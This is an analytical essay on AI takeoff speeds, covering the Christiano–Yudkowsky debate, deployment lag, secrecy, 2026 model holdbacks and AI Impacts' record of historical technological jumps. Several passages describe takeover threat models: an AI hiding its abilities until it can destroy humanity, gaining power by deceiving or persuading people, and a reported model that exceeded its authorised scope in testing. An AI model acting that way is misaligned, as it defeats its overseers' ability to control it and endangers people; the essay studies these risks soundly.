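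AI systems learn from human culture from the start, which considerably weakens the analogy with chimpanzees, but an ingredient could still be missing. A language model usually doesn't retain what it works out while somebody is using it. If a new design did, and thousands of copies pooled what they had learned, that could cause another jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Such an AI would also begin with existing human knowledge, whereas early humans had to build theirs up over thousands of generations. Starting inside a culture therefore removes one cause of a jump but makes any remaining cause more powerful.

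### Universality, and understanding that "clicks"

Some people think the missing ingredient is universality. In their view, a weak AI is like a person with a handicap that shrinks until one day the person can keep learning without limit. Christiano expected designers to build universality in early. He also thought that people could already have made universal AIs in 2018 if they had tried, but didn't because universality wasn't important to performance and the systems would have been really slow.

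He said that the argument for this was too complicated to give there and that his case didn't depend on it. A crude example is a program that tries every possible program in order of length, tests each on a task and keeps the best. It would be universal, with no upper limit on its ability, but too slow for anyone to pay for. There are about 10^30 programs that are 100 binary digits long, and a machine testing a billion billion of them a second would need some 40,000 years to finish just those.

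If Christiano is right, people have had universality for years in a form too slow to matter, and the valuable thing is universality at a reasonable speed. Speed comes in degrees, so a company could sell a slow universal system, then a faster one. Some readers were unpersuaded, and one asked him to elaborate. Yudkowsky said he had no idea why Christiano was making the argument, and could only guess that he meant to show universality wasn't sudden or hard to reach. The doubt is reasonable, since Christiano gave neither a design nor a test to support the claim. Also, a universal system too slow to ever learn anything useful is no evidence that a useful one will improve gradually.

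Yudkowsky found it very plausible that AI would first become universal while still weaker than a human, but he didn't think this guaranteed years of warning. Developers might respond to such an exciting result by giving the system a hundred times more computing power. It might also have abilities that our ancestors lacked when they became general, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic and reaching superhuman strength at Go after a day of practice against itself.

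A related idea is that understanding "clicks". Because everything connects to everything else, a mind might go quickly from understanding little to understanding nearly everything. Christiano included this in his list of arguments for fast takeoff and said he didn't yet understand it. Yudkowsky replied that he meant something different, that a core of overlapping abilities, trained on one set of problems, turns out to work on very different ones. He offered the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models, as a case where many things seemed to click at once. That example partly supports the case for continuous progress, because OpenAI got most of the improvement by making the same kind of model about a hundred times larger. If abilities click when a developer adds scale, nobody has to discover anything, and competitors who can afford the scale can follow.

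### Byrnes, LeCun and the wrong kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the most detailed recent defence of the view that an ingredient is missing. In *Foom and doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that large language models don't have it. He locates it in the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he takes to be a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million units. The design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, and it took humans from the savannah to farming, computers and rockets without modification. Nobody knows how it works, despite decades of research, so he concludes that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

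Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which brings abilities quickly but limits them to what people already know. Children learn differently. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, but Byrnes says a language model trained without any grammatical text would not.

He expects the new kind of AI to need little computing power or further research once somebody finds it. He thinks one consumer gaming chip might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. He guesses that getting from the first version that looks clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. By his account, the forecast scenario *AI 2027* puts the figure at millions of person-years.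 He expects this step to take at most two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points in the same week.

In response to Christiano's objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea, Byrnes concedes that it is rather rare for a very profitable technology to arrive suddenly when people could have invented it many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and a baseball bat with a new shape that became famous in 2025. Two of these are small conveniences. Nuclear chain reactions, which he lists as an arguable fourth, are closer in stakes to general intelligence.

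His answer to the claim that weaker versions would be valuable is more original. Weaker versions of the new AI will have to compete with language models, which already do a great deal, so they will attract little attention and make little money until they can do something language models can't. The better today's AI is, the longer a rival kind can improve without drawing much commercial interest. So the market could be full of useful intermediate systems, as Christiano predicted, and none of them need be a precursor of the new kind.

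One commenter on the essay argued that a takeoff from a new kind of AI would still be slower than this. Researchers would have a poor version before a good one, and could combine the poor version with language models, so its benefits would become part of the existing trend. They would also get it working on enormous clusters before they got it working on a gaming chip. The commenter doubted that a simple idea implies a quick path to results. A thirty-page guide could convey much of the core of modern language models, yet reaching their present abilities took many years.

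The two also disagreed about AlphaZero, which Byrnes compares to the new AI because it took a lot of work to reach a skilled human's level and very little more to pass everyone. The commenter estimated that going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the average, to strongly superhuman play, at about 7.5, probably took 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI near the level of top humans, the commenter expected slower returns, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computing power. A laboratory can't add that much overnight unless, as Byrnes believes, the algorithm needs so little that the laboratory could still supply 40,000 times more.

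Another reader argued that the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts, because evolution improves designs by small steps and each step has to be useful. The reader admitted that one part might still provide most of the value. Someone else replied that people copying a finished steam engine piece by piece might see nothing move until they fitted the last piece, even though engineers had improved the original gradually. This is a good reply, but it applies mostly to people who copy the brain. Researchers who build up from language models are in the position of the original engineers.

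Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. This commits him only to the first step of the argument, that language models lack something essential. Someone who accepts that step can also think that the missing part is complicated or will take years to make work, and so expect AGI to come later but not necessarily suddenly.

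### Has scale already supplied the ingredient?

The opposing view is that general ability came from scale and has been developing visibly for years. Language models translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems without a separate design for each task. Researchers have also built several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design behind these models, that perform about as well but not much better. Some infer that the exact algorithm matters less than the amount of data and computing power. Others reply that the alternatives may all share the same limitation.

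In 2021 Yudkowsky called the generality of such systems "weirdly shallow" and said that they hadn't yet generalised much outside areas with huge amounts of data. If those systems are on the path to AGI, the missing ingredient is already public, and the fourth step failed because the idea took years of scaling to produce results. Byrnes disagrees that they are on that path. In 2025 he said that neither more kinds of data nor further training on problems with checkable answers would take language models to superintelligence, and that people would find out "quite soon".

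Reasoning models offer a way to test whether a new ingredient brings a jump in capability. Developers train these language models, by rewarding correct answers, to work through a problem at length before replying. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024, and many people saw it as a new direction in AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an imperfect measure that covers this period and combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best score rose 5.9 points in three months, from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.9 in September.

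How many years of progress that rise equals depends on the earlier rate. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to June 2024, the best score rose by about 3.3 points a year. Epoch's fit to a longer period gives about 8 points a year. The table also shows the result after subtracting the gain expected in three ordinary months.

| Earlier rate (points a year) | Whole rise, in years of progress | Rise beyond the expected gain, in years | Rise needed for a ten-year jump |
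|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 33 points |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 80 points |

Every figure is under two years, and AI Impacts requires ten for a large jump. Even at the slower rate, which is more favorable to the fast view, the rise would have had to be more than five times as big to qualify.

The trend was steeper afterwards, at about 14 points a year by Epoch's estimate. Two years at that pace add 28 points, compared with 16 at the faster estimate of the earlier rate (8 points a year) and about 7 at the slower one (3.3). If reasoning models caused all of the difference, their effect grew over those two years by the equivalent of another year and a half of progress at the faster earlier rate, or about six and a half years at the slower one. They probably didn't cause all of it, since spending on AI was also rising. Either way, the new method brought a modest step followed by a steeper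 slope, which is closer to Soares's picture of new systems on faster curves than to an idea that makes AI general at once.

Byrnes can accept all of these numbers, because he sees this training as another addition to the wrong algorithm. But the result is some evidence against him. Reasoning was an ingredient that language models lacked, developers found a fairly simple way to add it, and the first version was only somewhat better than what people already had. His case now depends on the cortex containing a very different kind of ingredient, and the main evidence for that is still the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

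## The reply that weaker systems are deployed too slowly to matter

Christiano's argument can fail even if AI improves smoothly and developers already have every idea they need. Weaker systems can transform the world before stronger ones only if people use them widely, and laws, officials and habits may delay that for years. This delay between a system becoming possible and being widely used is called deployment lag. If the lag is long, the useful weaker systems that Christiano predicted may exist and work well while the world still looks ordinary, until somebody builds an AI that doesn't need anyone's permission.

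### Vaccines, translation and houses

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky attributed most of the lag to slow adoption, regulation and "bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries". He said that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy accounts for the rest of the wait. If testing and approval take another 300 days, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour shortens the whole process by about 0.3%, and no improvement in design can save more than a day. He expected this to continue until an AI was capable enough to get around the bureaucracy. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, but as of 2021 he thought it had hardly affected the world outside the laboratory.

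The vaccine example supports his case less strongly than he suggests. Some of the 300 days are spent finding out whether the vaccine works, which takes time whoever is in charge. The lag can also shrink when the need is great enough. Vaccines had usually taken many years to reach the public, but regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within eleven months of scientists publishing the virus's genome. That was still far longer than it took to design them.

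His next example is AI that translates flawlessly, which could plausibly come years before AGI. But language is only one of the barriers to trade, migration and hiring abroad. A Brazilian nurse with a perfect AI translator would still need a visa and a German licence to work in Munich.

The house-building example weakens Christiano's case most. Yudkowsky says that if people care so much about doubling world output, they could open their borders and build houses, but those things are illegal, and it will be illegal for AIs to build houses too. Christiano's argument depends on people taking large gains once they are available. Governments have refused this very large gain for decades, and investors can't collect "absurd profits" from something the law forbids.

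However, the law still allows world output to double in four years when AI transforms only part of the economy. If AI transforms a third and the rest stays the same, that third has to quadruple, which means growing about 41% a year. If AI transforms only a tenth, that tenth has to grow elevenfold, or about 82% a year. These figures understate the growth Christiano needs, because the things AI makes plentiful also become cheap and then count for less in total output. So Yudkowsky needs barriers across most, but not all, of what people spend money on, such as housing, health care and transport, and he has a fairly good case for them there.

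Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the economic effects of spending on AI. Christiano imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research before the end. Yudkowsky expected bureaucratic obstacles to keep that research from adding much to world output, though he allowed that the spending itself could add hundreds of billions. An extra $300 billion would be about 0.3% of world output, a tenth of an ordinary year's growth. He also said that Tesla and Bitcoin had both soared in market value without much effect on the number of houses or steel production.

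Yudkowsky therefore expected output to stay near its trend until the world ended. He thought many forces pull output back towards the trend after a disturbance, but an AI that built its own microscopic machinery could escape them. For example, it wouldn't wait for approval from the FDA, the US drug regulator. Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Yudkowsky has seriously said AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

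Alexander adds that the approach might also look calm because a capable AI might hide what it can do. Suppose its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. This would explain a quiet final year, but Yudkowsky still needs slow deployment to explain the quiet years before it, when AI was too weak to plan such a thing.

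### Ten years of progress in a single year

Steady progress in the laboratory can cause a sudden change outside it if each new AI system takes less time to adopt than the last. Suppose developers build a useful system in 2030 that takes ten years to come into wide use, a better one in 2035 that is easier to adopt and takes five, and a still better one in 2040 that deploys itself immediately. All three then take effect in 2040. People have called this a sonic boom, because a plane flying at the speed of sound keeps up with its own noise, so all of it reaches a listener at once.

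The result depends on how quickly the lag falls. The table gives each system's lag and the year it takes effect.

| Year the AI becomes possible | Lag falls one year per year | Lag falls more slowly | Lag falls all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 years: 2040 | 10 years: 2040 | 10 years: 2040 |
| 2035 | 5 years: 2040 | 8 years: 2043 | 10 years: 2045 |
| 2040 | none: 2040 | 6 years: 2046 | none: 2040 |

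If the lag falls more slowly, the systems arrive in order, and the world gets ten years of progress in six. If it falls all at once, the 2035 system never matters, because the 2040 system arrives five years before it. For all the systems to arrive together, the lag would have to fall by exactly one year every year, which would be a coincidence. But progress is almost as sudden if the lag falls by nine-tenths of a year each year. The three systems then take effect in 2040, mid-2040 and 2041, so ten years of progress arrive in one.

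These dates assume that everyone adopts a system at once. A ten-year lag might instead mean that a tenth of the eventual users adopt the system each year. Then by the end of 2038, when the 2030 system has been available for eight years and the 2035 system for three, 80% of users have the 2030 system and 30% have the 2035 system, so 2040 would not come as a surprise. Bunching is a danger mostly where a single decision blocks everyone, as when a country bans driverless cars and then permits them. Where the delay comes from thousands of firms learning to use a tool at different speeds, the early adopters give everyone else notice.

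### Intermediate systems and intermediate lags

Christiano accepted that people are slow to deploy current AI and would be quick to deploy very powerful AI, but he replied that there will be AI in between that takes an intermediate time to deploy. A hospital has to change its equipment, records and routines to use a program that reads X-rays. An AI that could do everything a newly hired doctor can do would need little more than a new doctor does. An AI between these two, which could read the hospital's manuals and ask colleagues questions, would presumably take less time to deploy than the X-ray program and more than the AI that could do a doctor's job.

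He also thought builders would trade quality for ease of use. Suppose that in 2035 a company can make one of two products, and that in 2040 a far stronger AI will make both obsolete. The better product would be worth $100 billion a year but takes five years to install, so it earns nothing. The worse one would be worth $40 billion a year but takes one year to install, so it earns $160 billion before 2040. A company that foresees the bunching has a strong reason to sell the worse product, and doing so helps prevent the bunching.

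AI Impacts' audio player example offers some support for this. The less a product improves on its predecessor, the less hurry anyone is in. If so, a long lag may only mean that the new system isn't much better yet, and the lag should shorten as AI becomes more valuable. But slow deployment could still weaken the case for continuous progress. AI Impacts wasn't worried by cheap copies of the first AGI because they would replace slightly worse software. If regulation has kept that software out of use, the copies would have no such software to replace, and the worry would return.

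### When this answer fails

Trading quality for ease of use most clearly fails to speed up deployment when the lag doesn't depend on how good the AI is, as in the last column of the table. A crude house-building robot needs the same planning permission as one that builds twice as well, and faces the same objections from neighbours. The lag stays at ten years, or lasts indefinitely, until there is an AI that can ignore the planning process. Regulators may even demand higher quality, since they tend to want a machine to be much safer than a person before they let it drive or prescribe drugs.

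Yudkowsky himself described how weak AI could remove some of the barriers in its way, though he called the scenario science fiction. A group might use fairly crude language models on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few countries to open their borders and permit building, and world output might then double over four years. His reaction was "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES". That is a fair statement of what he cares about, but he gives up the claim that law and habit are certain to hold back growth until then.

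Weaker systems may also be deployed too slowly. A system can matter before the AI that needs no permission only if it is deployed before that AI arrives. A two-year deployment lag is short by historical standards, but still too long if the stronger AI comes eighteen months later. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives some idea of how likely this is. If AGI takes less computing power to train than the paper's main estimate assumes, it puts the chance of a takeoff lasting under one year at about 40%, and of one lasting under three years at about 70%. Very few technologies have become widespread within three years of becoming possible, and those that have were mostly software that people could get for free.

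Yudkowsky pressed this point in an imaginary dialogue, where a character who defends slow takeoff proposes an AI that is widely adopted within a year, despite all the rules about how things must be done, and then takes four years to double the world economy. Yudkowsky asks what kind of AI this is, and why nobody manages to build a fully human-level one in those five years. A partial answer to the first question is that such an AI might be good at office work and poor at research. Christiano has no comparably specific answer to the second, and only expects AI's usefulness to keep rising at roughly its earlier pace. He did allow for a hard takeoff in which progress is bunched together because people refuse to use AI in AI research and then relent.

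### Keeping a system secret

Members of a reading group that discussed Christiano's essay pointed out that his tradeoff between quality and ease leaves out secrecy. Releasing a system shows rivals that it is possible and roughly what it can do, and they may work out how it works. A developer who would lose a lead by selling a weaker AI may prefer not to sell it.

Suppose the first company to build a transformative AI gains $1 trillion, each month of lead adds two percentage points to its chance of being first, and releasing a weaker system shortens its lead by three months. The release then lowers the company's chance of being first by six points, an expected loss of $60 billion, so the company should release the system only if it expects to earn more than that. If the prize is $10 trillion, the release has to earn more than $600 billion. Secrecy therefore becomes more attractive as the prize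 gets larger or closer, which is when Christiano's argument needs companies to be selling weaker systems.

In Yudkowsky's darker version of this reply, an AI can design tiny factories, but not well enough for its owners to protect the world with them. The owners wait to demonstrate the AI because doing so would bring them unwelcome attention without making them safer.

But a company that sells nothing has to fund its next system some other way, and few investors will pay for years without a product. Secrets also leak. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and that nobody can keep secrets among that many people. That seems right about methods over a year or two, but it gives less reason to expect that a particular trained model would become known within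 three months.

### What developers held back in 2026

In 2026 several developers held back working systems, citing safety more than secrecy. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the testing organisation METR evaluated in March. On 9 June, in its *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Anthropic wrote that one of them, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it runs without safeguards.

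OpenAI restricted access to the most powerful cyber functions of its model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that on 7 August, before the model's release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began giving selected organisations access. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

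OpenAI had planned to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which Business Today (2026) describes in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, and restricted access to it at first. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

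Developers have held models back before, so the gap between what exists and what is on sale may not be growing. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version until November, citing possible misuse. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. With Astra, less than four weeks passed between the August warning and the first release, although the model must have existed for some time before the warning.

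Months may be the wrong measure of deployment delays, however, because a delay of the same length leaves the public further behind when AI improves faster. When the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year, a seven-month delay left the public nearly 5 points behind. At the later rate of about 14 points a year, the same delay leaves the public about 8 points behind.

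A better estimate would need the date staff first used a system internally and its score at that time on a test also run on public models. Developers rarely publish the two together. Dividing the difference in scores by the yearly trend would give the gap in years of progress. Cybersecurity would need a separate figure, because most customers may get Astra's other abilities within weeks but never get its full cyber functions. Without such figures, the only evidence is the cases developers choose to announce, and a rise in announcements might only mean that developers have become more open.

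The events of 2026 fit neither side's 2021 picture very well. The companies held systems back before any regulator required it. Yudkowsky did not predict this in his account of bureaucratic delay, though he did expect sensible owners to refrain from using dangerous systems. But the same companies kept selling other AI at very large scale, and in Astra's case they sold most of the dangerous system as well.

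### Slow deployment as a reason to expect gradual change

Slow deployment doesn't make progress in AI itself any more sudden. In a discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado's essay about what might keep AI from speeding up the economy, one commenter told people who had taken such bottlenecks as evidence for a jump that they should instead move from expecting a slow takeoff with economic consequences to expecting a slow takeoff without them. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* similarly separates how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact grows, and notes that decisions about deployment affect the impact much more. Since Christiano's test concerns world output, an economy full of barriers could fail it even if capabilities improved smoothly in the laboratory.

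Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that AI is deployed slowly, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They hold that AI changes the economy only as people adopt it, and that adoption takes decades, as it did for electricity, computers and the internet. Firms have to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged below 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it lasted. They say the Roman Empire would have had an industrial revolution if steam power had been enough. They conclude that building AGI would have no immediate effect on the economy, and that powerful AI would change the world about as gradually as weak AI does.

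Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* sets this out at length and goes further, arguing that progress in AI itself depends on adoption. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the argument, each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one, because AI needs experience of real work to improve. It also reports a counter-suggestion that an AI that became extremely good at a few tasks, such as programming, might pick up general skills that let it improve elsewhere with little feedback. If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, bunching can't happen, because developers couldn't build the 2035 system until people were using the 2030 one.

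Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about whether an AI needs people's permission to gain power. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, from power, which is how much it can change its surroundings. They think people decide how much power to grant. An AI might know more than any medical researcher, but it can't do a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run experiments on patients, and they think society shouldn't and won't. They add that businesses have strong reasons not to use AI without oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI would get power without anyone granting it, by deceiving or persuading people or by building things they don't know about.

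Both positions allow for an economy that looks calm for years, so output figures can't show which is right. Evidence about whether AI systems keep to the limits their operators set is more relevant. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model went beyond its authorised scope during testing. This is some evidence against the idea that AI has only the power people grant it, though the fact that OpenAI noticed and didn't release the model suggests that people can withhold power. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI might be able to speed up its own improvement without limit. That might have some sudden effects even if wide adoption stayed slow, and they want early-warning systems for it.

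## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

Christiano and AI Impacts both appealed to history in 2018, but neither had collected much historical evidence. AI Impacts had been looking for past jumps since 2015 and had verified about five. After two more years of searching, Grace, who led the project, moved slightly towards the opposing view. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that large jumps seemed more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

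### How AI Impacts searched

The group gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each suggestion, it then looked for a measure with a usable history. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example in which somebody reports that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, and the researchers look for data on the strength of hooks, their yearly cost, and the number of fish one hook can catch. The group never finished about fifty of the suggestions, usually for lack of data or time. The finished part covers 38 trends in 21 areas, though the opening of Grace's post gives 37 trends.

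For each new record, a researcher decided whether the trend up to that point had been a straight line or steady percentage growth. The trend could start at any earlier record that seemed to begin the current pattern, and the past rate was the average rate of progress from that starting point to the previous record. The researchers then converted each jump into years of progress at that rate, as with the chess ratings, and subtracted the years that had passed since the previous record.

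A jump of ten to a hundred years counts as moderate, and one of more than a hundred as large. The 2018 review used "large" for anything over about ten years. Finally, a researcher judged whether the new record clearly broke with an established trend. If it did, the jump is "robust". A record can be a thousand years ahead of a line through four scattered points and still not be robust, because those points don't establish a trend.

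### One bridge, from past rate to jump

The George Washington Bridge opened in New York in 1931 with a main span, the distance between its two towers, of 3,501 feet. In AI Impacts' data, the world's longest span grew from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, or about 12.4 feet a year. The new bridge added 1,651 feet, which would have taken 134 years at that rate but took two, putting it 132 years ahead of trend. The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge* also describes the span as "virtually double" that of its largest predecessor.

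The result depends heavily on assuming a straight-line trend. If spans had been growing by a steady percentage, the rate was about 1.1% a year, and an 89% increase equals only 56 years of growth. The jump then shrinks to 54 years and is no longer large. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports that neither shape fits the record well, and that the set of bridges that count as jumps varies with the line. Five of the eight bridges on the list, including this one, counted as jumps under every line the researchers tried. Grace considers this bridge the only one clearly out of the ordinary.

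A new theory was partly the cause. The bridge's designer believed that a very long deck needs less stiffening because its own weight steadies it, so he made the deck about 350 times as long as it was thick, when the usual ratio was 60. Later builders went further, and from 1931 to 1998 the record span grew by about 45 feet a year, more than three times the old rate.

### What the search found

Sixty-three events put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend. Ten of them produced large, robust jumps, and five more produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. For the other 48, the trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. By the ten-year standard of 2018, the group's count of clear cases had risen from about five to fifteen.

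The ten largest jumps came from an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, two telegraph cables, a German gun that could shell Paris from 75 miles away, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the bridge, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile, and a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Four of them were in measures of speed across the Atlantic.

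AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, sorts the trends by what they measure. A "feature" is a good quality of a product or physical system that isn't the main purpose of most people's work on it, such as the size of a ship. A "performance" measure is closer to that purpose. The table counts every jump of at least ten years, whether or not it is robust.

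| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Share with a jump | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of ships | 16 | 81% | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | Brightness of light sources | 8 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Product performance | Cotton one worker can clean in a day | 6 | 33% | 0.3 |
| Everything else | Deaths from syphilis | 8 | 13% | 0.6 |

Christiano's profit argument predicts this pattern, since people who want a result badly will already have found the easy improvements. But the performance group has only six trends. Grace also counted just three measures of overall value for money. None of them jumped, but they were the hardest to find data for, so jumps could have gone unnoticed.

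Grace also noticed a pattern that is less favorable to the gradual view. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those the change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

### Telegraph cables, argon flashes and a flight

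Until 1858 every message between Europe and America went by ship, and the fastest ships were gaining about a fifth of a knot a year. The first Atlantic telegraph cable then carried messages about thirty times as fast as a ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts this jump, for a 140-character message, at 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. The cable failed within about six weeks, and the second, in 1866, was another jump, of 1,335 years. The second figure is smaller only because the previous rate now included the first cable, and at the ships' rate it would be about 165,000 years. Beyond a certain point, the size of a jump in years mostly reflects how slow earlier progress was.

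The length of the message matters too. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The telegraph was also already in use on land, so somebody who tracked the speed of messages everywhere would have seen the cable coming for years.

Argon flashes, which engineers make by setting off explosives in argon gas, were about 45 times as bright in 1943 as any earlier artificial light. AI Impacts calculated that this much progress would have taken roughly a thousand years at the earlier rate, but Grace did not consider the finding robust, because the earlier trend consists of a handful of points spread over more than two thousand years. The growth rate changed more clearly, from around half a percent a year before then to an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers.

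The 1919 flight put transatlantic travel speed 351 years ahead of trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace makes a similar point about missiles. An unpowered object has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross the ocean, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, and anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

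These two cases support both sides. The measure did jump, as Yudkowsky would expect at a threshold. But armies had already used weaker aeroplanes throughout the First World War, so a 351-year jump in one of the things aeroplanes were used for is consistent with Christiano's claim that useful intermediate systems come first.

### The atomic bomb

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Gunpowder scores about 0.5, and the strongest chemical explosive of 1942 scored about 1.85. That is an increase of about 0.11% a year over more than eleven centuries, or a doubling roughly every 600 years. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, scored about 4,500, even with the weight of its casing and machinery included. This was about 2,400 times the previous record, or a little over eleven doublings, which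 would have taken about 7,000 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* tried other trend lines and still got more than 3,000 years. It attributes the size of the jump to the large difference between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction.

Cost is a different matter. The table gives the group's estimates in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
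|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| All atomic bombs to 1946, with development | $111,000 |
| New US weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, the first atomic bombs were no cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive power. They became cheaper later, as their cost fell about fortyfold over almost seventy years. But the estimates are weak. The figure for the cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the Nagasaki pilot, just before take-off, whether he knew what the bomb had cost. The conventional prices cover only the explosive, without the casing or fuse, so they understate what TNT cost to use. AI Impacts had no long series of prices, so it couldn't measure a jump in cost and concluded only that a big one was unlikely.

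An air force cares more about the area a bomb flattens than about its energy, and that area grows more slowly, roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy. About 740 one-ton bombs, spread perfectly, would therefore flatten as much area as one 20,000-ton bomb. Their TNT would cost about $8 million, against about $335 million for the atomic bomb, so the atomic bomb looks far worse by this measure. But at five tons a plane, the 740 bombs would need about 150 heavy bombers and their crews, while the atomic bomb needs one. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suspected that the cost of delivering weapons may have changed more abruptly than the cost of making them, because planes and crews cost much more than the bombs they carry.

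People who expect gradual change cite the atomic bomb because explosive power per unit of weight jumped, while the measure closer to what people pay for may have stayed on trend. Yudkowsky cites fission weapons as a case where one idea made a whole technology work.

Grace's 2015 post contains the best argument for Yudkowsky's reading, although she was examining the opposite one. She considered an explanation of gradual progress much like Christiano's $X and $X/2 argument, in which somebody would have taken any wonderful deal a year earlier, when it was merely a good one. The bomb doesn't fit this explanation because physicists in general didn't think such weapons possible until a few years before 1945, so nobody had considered the project and rejected it. Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant share of national output. AI Impacts wrote in a companion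 post that nuclear weapons seem to have become cost-effective to build before people discovered them.

No investor could have built a bomb half as powerful a little earlier for half the money, because the missing input was knowledge, not money. AI could jump in the same way if some idea nobody has thought of is already worth far more than it would cost to carry out. The bomb shows that such a jump is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is in AI, where thousands of well-funded people are searching for such ideas. Very few people were searching for a new source of explosive energy before 1938.

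### AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2

AI Impacts finished only two case studies from AI. One covers chess ratings, which jumped four years ahead of trend in 2008. The other covers AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and was a few years ahead of a trend only two years long. The group had once described Go, with ratings adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check, but its finished studies don't include it.

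DeepMind's 2016 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo has enough figures for a rough estimate of how fast Go programs had been improving. It rated AlphaGo and other programs on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess. Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial program in the comparison, scored 1,929. GNU Go, an older program about as strong as the best ones of the mid-2000s, scored 431. If the best programs took ten years to get from GNU Go's level to Crazy Stone's, they gained about 150 points a year.

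| Version of AlphaGo | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at 150 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, 1 graphics chip | 2,181 | 252 | 1.7 |
| One machine, 8 graphics chips | 2,890 | 961 | 6.4 |
| Many machines, 176 graphics chips (October 2015) | 3,140 | 1,211 | 8.1 |
| Many machines, 48 of Google's AI chips (March 2016) | 3,739 | 1,810 | 12.1 |

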